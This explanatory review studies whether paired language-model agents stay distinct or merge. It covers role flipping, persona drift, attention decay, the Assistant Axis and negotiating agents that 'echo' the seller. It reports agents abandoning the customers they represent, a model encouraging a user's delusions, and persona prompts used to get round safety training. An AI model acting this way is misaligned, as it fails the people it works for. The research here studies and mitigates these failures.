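# Whether two language models in conversation stay two agents or act as one

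## How two language models are set up to talk, and what separate identity would mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Developers turn a model into an *agent* by running it in a loop with its own instructions, its own message history and sometimes tools, such as access to a booking system. Agents can talk to people as well as to other agents, with whom they might negotiate prices, check each other's code or debate a question.

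Often both agents in such a conversation run on the same model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes a research product from the AI company Anthropic that coordinates several copies of its model Claude, prompting one to search and another to handle citations. A pair in which one agent writes and the other checks was "among the most deployed" designs by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).

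Do two such agents stay two, each with its own role and aims, or do they end up acting as one speaker would? An *instance* is one running conversation of a model, and instances of the same model share every weight. Two instances that receive exactly the same text compute the same odds for the next token, apart from small numerical noise. Any lasting difference between them has to come from the *context*, which is all the text a model receives when it writes its next message. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a single model by having it play every participant in a group conversation, and calls the result a "single-model simulation".

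Shared weights do not give two agents shared knowledge, though. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of agents solve a maze by talking. Each agent got a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed everything. Most of the 32 models could at least partly solve the maze when one agent held both maps. Nearly all did worse when two copies of the model held one map each. In one exchange, two copies of grok-3, each with its own context, used different coordinate conventions. One gave positions as row and column, and the other as column and row. The mismatch stayed hidden at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same either way.

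### How the messages travel

A model keeps no memory between calls, so Anthropic's developer guide, *Working with messages*, tells developers to send the full conversation each time they want another message. The conversation is sent as a list of items, each with content and a role. Davidson and colleagues explain that most current models recognise three roles. A system message holds high-level instructions, a user message holds what the user submits, and an assistant message holds what the model wrote. An older format, shown in Anthropic's notes on switching to the new one, put the whole dialogue into one string of text, with the word Human or Assistant before each turn. In the newer format, a role is still a label attached to text.

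This format has no role for a second model, so a small program relays the messages. It sends the first agent's context to a model, then adds the reply to that agent's history as an assistant message and to the other agent's history as a user message. Next it sends the other agent's context to a model, which may be the same one, and adds the reply to both histories with the roles reversed. This repeats until an agent signals the end or the program reaches its turn limit.

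Take an invented hotel booking with four messages. The relay program produces these two contexts:

| Text | Tag in the customer agent's context | Tag in the hotel agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| "Book a room for one night. Spend at most $150." | system | (absent) |
| "Sell a room. Earn as much as you can." | (absent) | system |
| "Please begin." (from the program) | user | (absent) |
| "I need a king bed for Thursday night." | assistant | user |
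| "Room 202 is free, at $170." | user | assistant |
| "Could you do $145?" | assistant | user |
| "I can do $150 with breakfast." | user | assistant |

The four messages have the same wording in both contexts, but their tags are swapped. Each agent is the assistant in its own history, and its partner is the user. The line "Please begin" gives the first speaker a message to answer, because some providers reject a history that opens with an assistant message. If the two system messages were also identical, the contexts would differ only in their tags and opening.

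OpenAI's reference for developers describes user messages as "Messages sent by an end user", and AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* notes that Anthropic trains Claude on alternating user and assistant turns. An agent's partner therefore occupies the user slot, which training reserved for a human who needs help. Davidson and colleagues warn that this can make models too agreeable, and that an experiment on how two AIs deal with each other may then reflect how an AI deals with a person.

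The customer agent has the harder role. Selling and advising resemble what developers train chat assistants to do, but in the training conversations humans made the requests and decided when to leave. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measures how well assistant models play the human. In one test, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks for the answer, and the model playing the user writes the next turn. If that turn offers one or two of the choices, the model has slipped back into the assistant's role. Over 2,000 questions, GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, and three smaller assistant models did so between 63% and 80% of the time. A model that the researchers trained on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations stayed in the role 94% of the time. The assistants tested are now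 old, and the exact rates will have changed. Still, the contrast suggests that assistant training is the obstacle, since a small model with different training had little trouble.

### Other ways to connect two speakers

Davidson and colleagues kept the swapped histories, so each model still receives its partner's messages in the human's slot, but they told the models that these messages come from another agent. The system prompt says that the user only relays the messages, and each one starts with "[other agent]".

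A shared transcript avoids the swap. The program puts the whole dialogue so far into a single user message, written like a play with a name before each line, and asks the model for one character's next line. Both agents read the same history, though private instructions can still differ between calls. An agent's earlier lines no longer carry the assistant tag, so only the name marks them as its own. Davidson and colleagues expect this design to reduce the excess agreeableness, but also to take the model away from the back-and-forth messages that its developers optimised it for.

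In the design with the least separation, one model writes both sides of the conversation in a single pass. The characters' names divide the text, and nothing is hidden from either side because both share one context. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared such scripts with conversations between two agents that each had only their own character's goals and secrets, and with an in-between version where separate agents could read each other's. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each played 450 scenes per design, and GPT-4 scored how far the characters reached their goals.

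Scripts scored clearly higher than agents with private goals. Letting the agents read each other's information closed the gap when the task was to find a friend in common, but not when it was to bargain. The characters in a script always struck a deal, whereas agents with private goals tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. The bargaining result suggests that hidden information is only part of what keeps two speakers apart. A single writer can make each character give way just enough, but two agents writing from their own sides do not automatically do this, even when they can read each other's instructions. These are 2024 models, but *Resonant Minds* (2026) again found that scripts did better at reaching goals, although the writer, which could see both sides, revealed the characters' secrets.

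Another option is to keep one history and have the model alternate between the two tags. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested how models handle the less familiar role, the user's. Each of 11 models answered a question and then, with the same weights, wrote the user's next message. The study measured how often that message genuinely reacted to the answer. When the models always chose the most probable token, most of them hardly ever wrote such a message. Instead, they repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. Skill at the task did not help. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school maths problems, but its rate of genuine follow-ups on them was near zero. The swapped design avoids this weakness because each agent always writes as the assistant.

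### What can make two copies differ

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its identity, objective, tools, utility (the rule that scores an outcome for that agent) and underlying language model. In *self-play*, two instances of the same model talk to each other, and the other four can differ between them. In *mixed-play*, two different models talk to each other, so the weights differ too.

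In their hotel scenario, the *role prompt*, the instruction that tells an agent who it is, can be as short as "You are a customer agent." The customer's system prompt adds a budget of $150 a night, a preference for a king bed, and one point for every dollar under budget. The hotel agent earns a tenth of a point per dollar of profit, plus extra points for selling amenities. Each prompt forbids its agent to reveal the scoring rule. Only the hotel agent has the tool that makes a booking, and the program passes only their messages between them.

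Private facts and tools separate two copies of a model more firmly than role prompts do. A copy may fail to follow its role prompt, but it cannot act on a budget that never entered its context or use a tool it does not have. Designers can also remove separation on purpose. Anthropic's guide contrasts helper agents that each work in their own context with agents that read and write one shared store. Agents with a shared store can build on each other's findings, but they may also answer each other in loops that never converge.

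A simpler method is to label the speakers. An *identity marker* is any label that shows who is speaking, and the role tag is the most basic one. OpenAI's chat interface has an optional name field for telling apart participants with the same role. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers names for "preventing confusion about who said what". Support for such labels is inconsistent. *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reported that the company's newer interface rejected the name field. Google's A2A, a protocol through which agents send each other requests, has agents publish a card that describes their identity and skills. But its messages allow only two roles, "user" and "agent", so an agent that makes a request still speaks as the user. Programs can also require an agent to fill in a "role" field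 with every message, a remedy that researchers have tried on customer agents.

*Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people in a text, found no fixed "user slot" or "assistant slot", meaning a place in memory reserved for that speaker. One slot held the earlier person introduced by whichever role was currently speaking. Facts from the user lasted longer into the conversation, but the model stored the user's and the assistant's descriptions of themselves just as it stored facts about made-up characters. The study concerns memory for descriptions and leaves open how a model treats authorship, but it gives a reason to doubt that the tag "assistant" marks out a protected self.

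Chance also separates copies. A model draws each token from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At zero the model takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran the ordinary models in *Echoing* at 0.1, and their conversations still varied. Most models accessed over the internet are not fully repeatable anyway, which is why Davidson and colleagues ran at least 100 games with each same-model pair. A random difference isn't tied to either copy and may be reversed in the next run. But it can have a lasting effect if one copy happens to propose a plan and both histories then record who proposed it. Temperature can also change more than wording. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, raising it from 0 to 1 increased one Qwen3.5 model's rate of real follow-ups on the maths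 problems from zero to 22%.

### Three questions about identity

Whether two agents stay distinct involves three questions: whether a model can tell its own words from another's, whether it keeps the role it was given, and whether it behaves differently from its partner. The answers differ in the available evidence. Outside observers can study all three by reading and comparing the models' text, but they can't determine this way whether a model has experiences, since a system could pass or fail every such test with or without them.

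In a live conversation, a model can easily tell which words are its own because they carry the assistant tag. A fair test of *self-recognition* must therefore remove the tags, show the model passages written by itself and by others, and compare its accuracy with chance. Tags can also mislead, because assistant messages in a history need not come from Claude, as Anthropic's guide points out. A tester can therefore put text from another source under the model's own tag and check whether the model continues as though it had written it.

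Judging whether a model keeps its role requires a standard for what belongs to that role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole negotiations and a description of each side's job. GPT-4o then judged whether an agent spoke or decided as its partner would, which agent did so, and in which message this began. Human reviewers of 150 conversations agreed with its judgments 91% of the time. But when other models judged a common sample, the share of conversations flagged ranged from 28% for GPT-4o to 46%. Rates from one judge are fine for comparing agents but less reliable as absolute numbers. The multiple-choice test by Naous and colleagues avoids this problem because a program can search the text for the answer choices, but the test catches only one kind of slip.

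To see whether two agents behave differently, researchers compare what they produce. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, turned each reply in a debate into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. The distance between two lists then shows how unlike the replies are. For models A and B they compute

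C = 1 − (distance between A's and B's last replies when they debate each other) ÷ (distance between their last replies when each debates a copy of itself).

A value of 0 means the two models got no closer during the encounter, 1 means they finished with identical replies, and a negative value means they moved apart. A simpler approach is to count disagreements. In the maze games, the odds of any disagreement between two copies of one model were 0.6 times the odds for two different models.

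The answers can differ within a single conversation. When the weaker gpt-4.1-mini opened a maze game, its stronger partner o3 adopted some of its looser writing style but still held its own map and proposed its own coordinate system. Distance can also mislead, since two copies will write different things simply because one was told to defend a policy and the other to attack it. *Differentiation*, in a useful sense, is a difference that stays with one agent from turn to turn and that researchers can trace to which agent is acting. For comparison, Ko and Geiping also ran debates in which both copies got the same neutral role of "discussant", so that any remaining difference could not come from assigned sides.

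## Role flipping and persona drift in the first two-agent dialogues

Researchers saw roles blur soon after they began letting chat models talk to each other. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human who normally steers a chatbot through a long task with a second agent. This "AI user" gave instructions to an "AI assistant" until the task was done. Both agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model.

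A person supplied only a rough idea and two occupations. In the main example, the idea was a trading bot for the stock market, the assistant agent played a Python programmer and the user agent played a stock trader. A third agent turned the idea into a concrete task, a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades based on their sentiment. The program then gave the two agents their system prompts and left them to prompt each other.

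The two prompts were nearly mirror images, each written in the partner's voice so that "I" meant the other agent. The programmer's prompt included the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The trader's prompt had the same ban on flipping, followed by "You will always instruct me." The trader, as the user, had to write one instruction at a time, under the labels "Instruction" and "Input". The programmer, as the assistant, had to start with "Solution" and end with "Next request". It was told never to ask questions, because the researchers had noticed that an assistant's questions could lead to a flip.

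This worked in the trading-bot conversation, where the user gave more than a dozen instructions, from installing software to placing trades, and the assistant answered each with a solution. But the researchers generated 75,000 such conversations and found four recurring failures. In *role flipping*, the assistant starts giving the instructions. Other assistants repeated what the user had written. When one user requested an exercise to help actors take direction, the assistant announced an exercise and then copied the request word for word. Some assistants gave empty replies, such as promising to write a script but not including one. Some pairs thanked each other and said goodbye endlessly.

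### A flipped exchange

In one of the paper's examples, about reviewing translated documents, the user instructs the assistant to provide access to a shared folder. The assistant should reply with a solution, but it begins its message with "Instruction", the user's label. It says it has access and asks for the first document, then also fills in the "Input" line with the title of a document translated from English to French.

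The user now replies as an assistant would. It apologises that "as an AI language model" it cannot see the documents, and offers advice on grammar and punctuation if given the second document's name and original language. The assistant tells the user to provide the name and language, then supplies both itself on the next line.

The assistant may have flipped roles by copying its partner's format, since the user's messages began with "Instruction". The user's apology looks more like a reversion to the model's training as an assistant. By the last message, one agent is writing both the request and the answer, so the two have not cleanly swapped roles.

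The endless goodbyes are closer to single-entity behaviour, in which two agents act as one speaker would, because neither agent is instructing or solving anything and their lines are interchangeable. In one of these conversations the assistant wrote "It seems like we are stuck in a loop", but the goodbyes resumed. The agents had no way to stop the program from inside the conversation. Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave the user a marker to send when the task was done, and set the program to end any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction or which reached 40 messages. These rules limit how long a flip can continue but do not prevent one. Role flipping also occurs in newer models than gpt-3.5-turbo. Shekkizhar and colleagues found customer agents taking on the seller's role in 2025 models.

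### Measuring drift between two copies

*Persona drift* is a slower failure, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned character or instructions. A year after CAMEL, a different group, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. The copies had different system prompts from a set of 100. Each prompt set a requirement that a program could check, such as using a certain language or answer format, or remembering a fact.

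Suppose one copy is prompted to reply in French and its partner is prompted to be joyful. To test the French speaker at round five, the researchers take the conversation up to that point and replace the partner's latest message with a probe question, "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A language detector then scores how likely the copy's answer is to be in French, from 0 to 1. The probe never enters the real conversation, so it cannot remind the copy of its instructions.

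Over 200 random pairs of prompts, the average score fell gradually but substantially within eight rounds. The researchers also gave the same agent its partner's probe, and its score on that probe rose. The agent increasingly behaved as its partner's prompt required, although it had never received that prompt and had only read messages from a copy that was following it.

The rise looks like merging, though part of it may come from agents switching from French to English. A mood detector built for English will probably find little joy in a French sentence, so an agent that lapses into ordinary friendly English would score as more joyful without copying anyone. The averages do not separate the two effects. The researchers also ran conversations in which the partner had an empty system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift. An agent can therefore lose its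 own role even when its partner has no strong character for it to adopt.

### Attention decay

To write each token, a language model weighs all the tokens before it. These attention weights add up to 1, so the model can give one stretch of text more weight only by giving the rest less. Li, Liu and colleagues tracked π, the total weight on the system prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, then

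π = (tokens in the system prompt) ÷ (all tokens so far),

and π would decline smoothly no matter who was writing. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, they found a different pattern. π stayed almost level while the agent wrote a message and dropped sharply between one turn and the next, when the partner's text came in. The researchers called this *attention decay* and offered it as a hypothesis for the drift, since they had only seen the two occur together.

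Their mathematical explanation treats each token as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The system prompt's arrows fill a narrow cone, and under simplifying assumptions everything the agent writes stays close to that cone. A partner's tokens can point elsewhere, which widens the cone and makes the prompt a smaller part of what the model works with. But one of the proofs assumes that the partner's tokens are random, and a copy of the same model is about the least random partner available, so the explanation fits conversations with an unpredictable human better than self-play.

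The proposed fix, *split-softmax*, increases the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 4% of the attention would get 20%. This needs no retraining, but stronger settings lowered the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam. When the loss in exam score was small, repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages worked about as well. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in a conversation but worse later on. Developers who use a model through an API cannot change its attention weights, so repetition is the practical choice for them.

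Newer work supports the role of attention but questions the role of the partner. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, and measured how the difference between the models' internal states changed over the passage. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so each doubling of the text removed 32% to 38% of the remaining difference. Increasing attention to the prompt stopped or reversed this decline, which is stronger evidence for the role of attention than a correlation between two declining curves.

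Xiang attributes the fading to the growing length of the context, not to any pattern of dialogue. This is hard to reconcile with the level stretches that Li, Liu and colleagues saw within a turn, although Xiang also finds that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of how much of a prompt the model retains. If length is the cause, an agent would also drift from its role prompt in a long monologue, and a partner would speed this up mainly by adding text.

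An instruction can also continue to affect an agent through the messages it has already shaped. An agent that has written six messages in French has six examples to follow, even if the original instruction now has less influence. The conversation also contains six examples of the partner's style, which may be how the agent picks up that style.

Drift may level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures it as the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model that keeps to the goal, and predicts that this gap settles at a stable level. Eight rounds are too few to tell whether drift continues steadily or levels off.

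### Larger models and assigned personas

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, found that stronger models were worse at holding their character than weaker ones. Each of nine models talked to a copy of itself about 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, which psychologists had used to study how people grow close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the agents answered questionnaires with 40 scales, including extraversion, empathy and intimacy with the partner. The researchers counted a scale as stable if its score showed no statistically significant change.

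The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 had 23 stable scales, but the 70-billion version had only 6 and the 405-billion version had 7. From the smaller to the larger model, the count fell from 27 to 19 for Mixtral and from 20 to 16 for Qwen2. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 and GPT-4o had 5, though OpenAI had not published the size of either model.

Choi and colleagues think the pattern arose because the larger models made up memories and feelings for themselves and their partners. These inventions stayed in the conversation history, where later answers could draw on them. Small models often declined personal questions by saying they were AIs, or explained a concept in general terms. Their stability therefore came partly from avoiding personal answers, and is weak evidence of how well they would hold a role.

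Assigning a persona did not reliably help. The researchers gave GPT-4o and the largest LLaMA either outgoing, goal-oriented personas or sensitive, empathetic ones. GPT-4o went from 5 stable scales to 2 with the goal-oriented personas and to 6 with the empathetic ones. LLaMA improved from 7 to 16 with the goal-oriented personas and to 10 with the empathetic ones.

These counts are coarse, because a significance test can miss a real change or flag a tiny one. They also measure change over time, which doesn't show whether two agents are moving closer together or further apart. The researchers had paired similar personas because Frisch and Giulianelli had reported earlier in 2024 that GPT agents tended to adopt each other's personas. The study is therefore good evidence that agents change during a conversation, but weak evidence about whether they merge.

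### The Assistant Axis

The questionnaires and probes measure drift through what a model writes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internal activations of three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers each layer of a model produces as it processes a token. A layer's activations for one token mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to character traits.

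To find the direction for "assistant", the researchers had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For every character the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, left out the answers in which the model had not really played the part, and did the same for the model in its normal mode. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

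v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across the characters).

A model's position on the axis is how far its current activations point along v. Pushing the activations along v changes the model's behaviour. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. A harder push often made the models mystical or theatrical.

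The researchers then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 play a human user for up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

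This drift depends mostly on what the partner has just written, unlike the slow fading of a system prompt. The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, the user had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought Qwen back to the assistant range, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

To hold a model in place, the researchers used *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position τ on the axis. At each chosen layer the program replaces the activations h with

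h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h·v is the current position. Above τ the formula changes nothing. Below τ it adds just enough of v to bring the model back to the minimum. Some prompts try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and the capped model answered with more caution.

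### What the axis implies for a pair

Most of these conversations took place between two models, but one model played a person, and the researchers measured only the other. Ko and Geiping observe that earlier research on behavioural drift mostly used simulated users or repeated output from a single model. Since a partner's latest message strongly affects a model's position on the axis, two agents could plausibly move each other along it with each reply. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and none of their three models was a frontier model or was trained to reason before answering.

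The assistant end of the axis is also the wrong place for some roles. The models in these experiments drifted away from the assistant, whereas the user in CAMEL's flipped exchange reverted to acting as an assistant. Capping both agents near the assistant end would limit the drift but could make role flipping worse, leaving two assistants and nobody to give instructions. Training may involve a similar conflict, since Naous and colleagues found that better assistants make worse simulated users.

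In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on real chats, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations as a "user" direction. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed moderately in the opposite direction. Activation along the user direction weakened over multi-turn simulations. This is consistent with an agent playing the user gradually slipping back into the assistant's role, but the measurement alone does not prove that the weakening causes the slip.

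Steering the model along this direction made its messages shorter and more casual. In a test on real dialogues, it also increased how often the model predicted that the user would give up, from 48% to 67%. But steering exaggerated the user behaviour the prompts asked for, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users, and it could override individual users' profiles. An agent steered this way may sound less like its assistant partner but still fail to act like the particular person in its prompt.

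## Customer agents that take on the seller's role

In CAMEL, both agents were working on the same trading bot, so a role flip wasted effort but cost nobody money. But when two agents bargain for different people, an agent that takes on its partner's role may stop defending the person it represents. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at the software company Salesforce measured how often this happened in their 2025 study *Echoing*. An agent *echoes* when it abandons its assigned role and speaks or decides as its partner would, even if it doesn't repeat its partner's words.

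The researchers set up three kinds of deal (a hotel booking, a car sale and a purchase of industrial supplies) and a medical consultation that involved no purchase. Each agent could take up to 12 turns. Besides its share of the profit, the hotel agent earned ten points for completing a booking and lost five for selling below the listed price. The customer agent lost a point for every dollar over its budget. It also had a tool for saving offers.

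The study tested 22 versions of the customer agent, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Each version talked to three seller agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 66 pairings and more than 2,500 conversations. Most pairings joined two different models, so the study provides better evidence on whether an agent keeps its role than on what happens between copies of the same model.

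The judge, GPT-4o, counted a conversation as echoing if an agent sent even one message in its partner's role. Human reviewers agreed with 91.1% of its verdicts but considered about 13% of the conversations it flagged to be false alarms, so very low echoing rates are hard to interpret.

### A customer that speaks for the hotel

In one booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and GPT-5 played the hotel. The hotel offered a king room with breakfast and a 2 pm checkout for $145, and said it could go down to $140 if the customer confirmed right away. The customer accepted $140 and gave its name as John Smith. The hotel replied that Mr. Smith was all set and listed the dates, the rate and the extras.

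When the customer agent only had to say thank you, it instead wrote "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and repeated the booking details. It added "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" and asked whether it could help with anything else.

This slip did no harm, because the agents had already agreed on a price. In another booking it came earlier, when the hotel offered Room 103 with late checkout for $160. The customer, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether the hotel wanted to finalise the booking. Under the scoring rule in the published prompt, which has a budget of $150, the customer loses ten points at that price and gains eight for Wi-Fi and late checkout together, so a customer still pursuing its own score would have had a reason to keep bargaining.

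A customer agent that talks like the seller can still get a better price. In one car sale, the seller asked $35,500 for the car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it were the seller, offering to "include the backup camera for you" at a total of $35,000. The seller called this a great deal and went to prepare the paperwork, so the customer saved $1,000.

The customer can also take over the seller's role when the seller doesn't perform it. In one supply negotiation, the seller said it had no details on the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer, running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, then wrote a formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery in 25 days. The seller had made no offer for the customer to copy, so imitation of the partner's last message cannot fully explain the change of role.

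In some of these messages, the customer agent may have been trying to serve its client but addressed the hotel by mistake. It was booking on behalf of a human, and "I've saved that offer for you" would be a sensible thing to tell that human. One customer agent, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details back to the user, but the messages in its user slot came from the hotel. This does not explain the line about welcoming Mr. Smith to the hotel, which only the hotel could say.

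### How often agents echoed

Echoing rates across the three kinds of deal ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every setting, compared with 5% to 13% for GPT-4.1 and 2% to 10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's rate varied widely by setting, with 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel bookings and 17% in supply deals. Each version of the customer had only about 114 conversations on average, spread across the settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is much too large to be chance.

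Reasoning before answering reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and the rate barely changed between low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the reasoning texts that the researchers examined, models thought about prices and preferences but rarely checked whether their next message suited a customer. This may explain why reasoning helped so little, but the texts are weak evidence about causes, since some of them seemed to justify a decision that the model had already made.

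Customers echoed more than sellers in all three kinds of deal, but the study's design probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers picked seller models that rarely echoed, while the customers included models as small as Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's instructions for hotel bookings also listed warning signs of a customer talking like a hotel, but not of a hotel talking like a customer. A fairer comparison would test every model in both roles and describe both kinds of echoing to the judge in equal detail.

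Echoing was rarer in the medical consultations. Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of them, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18% and GPT-5 in 2%. The judge found no echoing by the other customer models. In one case, a patient agent began to interpret its own test results for the doctor, referring to "your home blood sugar readings". Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles apart. Echoing is also harder to spot in a consultation, because a patient can discuss symptoms and test results while staying in its role.

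The agents completed 93% of the conversations, so a test that only checked whether they finished would have missed most of the echoing. Conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the rest, so the confusion doesn't seem to have led either agent to stop early.

### Stronger prompts, reminders and a role field

The simplest remedy is a clearer role prompt, and the researchers compared three versions. The minimal one, "You are a customer agent", is slightly ambiguous because it could mean a customer service agent. The second told the agent to act as someone who needs a room and wants good value. The strongest added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success.

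Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in most conversations with each of the three prompts, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results. So the ambiguous wording was not the main problem, at least for the worst-affected model. All three prompts told the agent to be "conversational and friendly", which may have encouraged a customer-service tone.

The researchers then tried reminding agents of their role every few turns. Their program added the reminder to the end of the agent's own latest message in its history, which disrupted the conversation. One customer told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked if it needed anything else, and ended the message with the reminder "You are a customer agent". The agent had probably learned from its history that its messages should end this way. This way of delivering reminders failed, but Li, Liu and colleagues had put theirs before the partner's messages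 and found that they reduced drift.

Requiring the agent to begin every reply with a short description of its role worked much better. The program passed only the message that followed to the partner. Across 24 pairings of GPT and Claude Sonnet models, the echoing rate fell to about 9%. This may help because the model writes down its role just before the message, although the study did not test the order of the fields.

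The 9% cannot be compared with the 70% at the top of the original range because it excludes the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the worst performer. Those models were left out because they failed when they had to use tools and the required format together.

Stating a role also does not teach an agent to bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) required agents in car negotiations to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

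### Labelling the history from each agent's side

A follow-up study, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), got rid of echoing by changing the message labels in the agents' transcripts. It paired a client agent, which played a person with an everyday worry, with a responder agent told to chat like a peer. In the ordinary version, the client received a transcript with standard role labels, which may not have matched its own point of view. In the other version, the program labelled every message SELF or PARTNER from the viewpoint of the agent about to write. Both versions used the same models, personas and sampling settings.

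With the ordinary labels, human reviewers found echoing in the following shares of conversations:

| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With SELF and PARTNER labels, they found none in any of the nine pairings.

The client's model mattered most, as in the Salesforce study. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek also echoed most when the responder was the same model, but Qwen did not, so the table only weakly supports the idea that copies are especially prone to merging. In one conversation between two agents, a client that had felt overwhelmed by financial planning soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it told the responder, "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it.

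The result shows that mismatched labels can cause echoing, but they probably did not cause it in the Salesforce negotiations. Customer agents echoed there even though each agent's history was apparently already written from its own point of view. The published code for the reminders suggests this, because it looks for the agent's own last message under the assistant tag.

Low rates of echoing may include false alarms. Luo and Laban's AI judge flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with SELF and PARTNER labels, but human reviewers saw no echoing in them. The Salesforce study used a different judge, but some of the 9% that remained with the role field could also be false alarms.

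### Training and fading instructions

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues think echoing happens mainly because chat models are trained to help customers but not to act as customers. Adam Earle, one of the researchers, argues in Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* that two models trained to be so accommodating can keep agreeing with each other. In the article's example, a shopper's agent returning shoes accepts a 15% restocking fee and then suggests that the shop should charge more. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence for the theory, and Salesforce, which sells software for business agents, presents its own product plans as the solution.

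The training explanation fits the difference between customers and sellers, as far as that difference is real. But training alone does not predict that patients would echo far less than hotel guests, since both are equally human roles. In Luo and Laban's study, the responder was instructed to avoid structured advice and act as a peer, and the clients echoed often. The two studies are consistent with the idea that an agent is less likely to become the helper when its partner has clear authority. The studies also labeled the conversation history differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

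The other explanation is attention decay. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely in later turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites further studies in which several kinds of model followed their instructions less well as conversations went on.

However, the timing could reflect either a fading instruction or the stage of the deal. Many completed deals ended within ten turns, so agents are often confirming the terms and saying goodbye by turn 7 or 8. Sellers normally use stock phrases such as "your booking is confirmed", so a customer agent that copies the tone of the closing will sound like a seller. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did echo, it was around turns 3 and 4, which is early for an instruction to have faded. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding small talk before the bargaining and checking whether echoing follows the number of turns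 or the stage of the deal.

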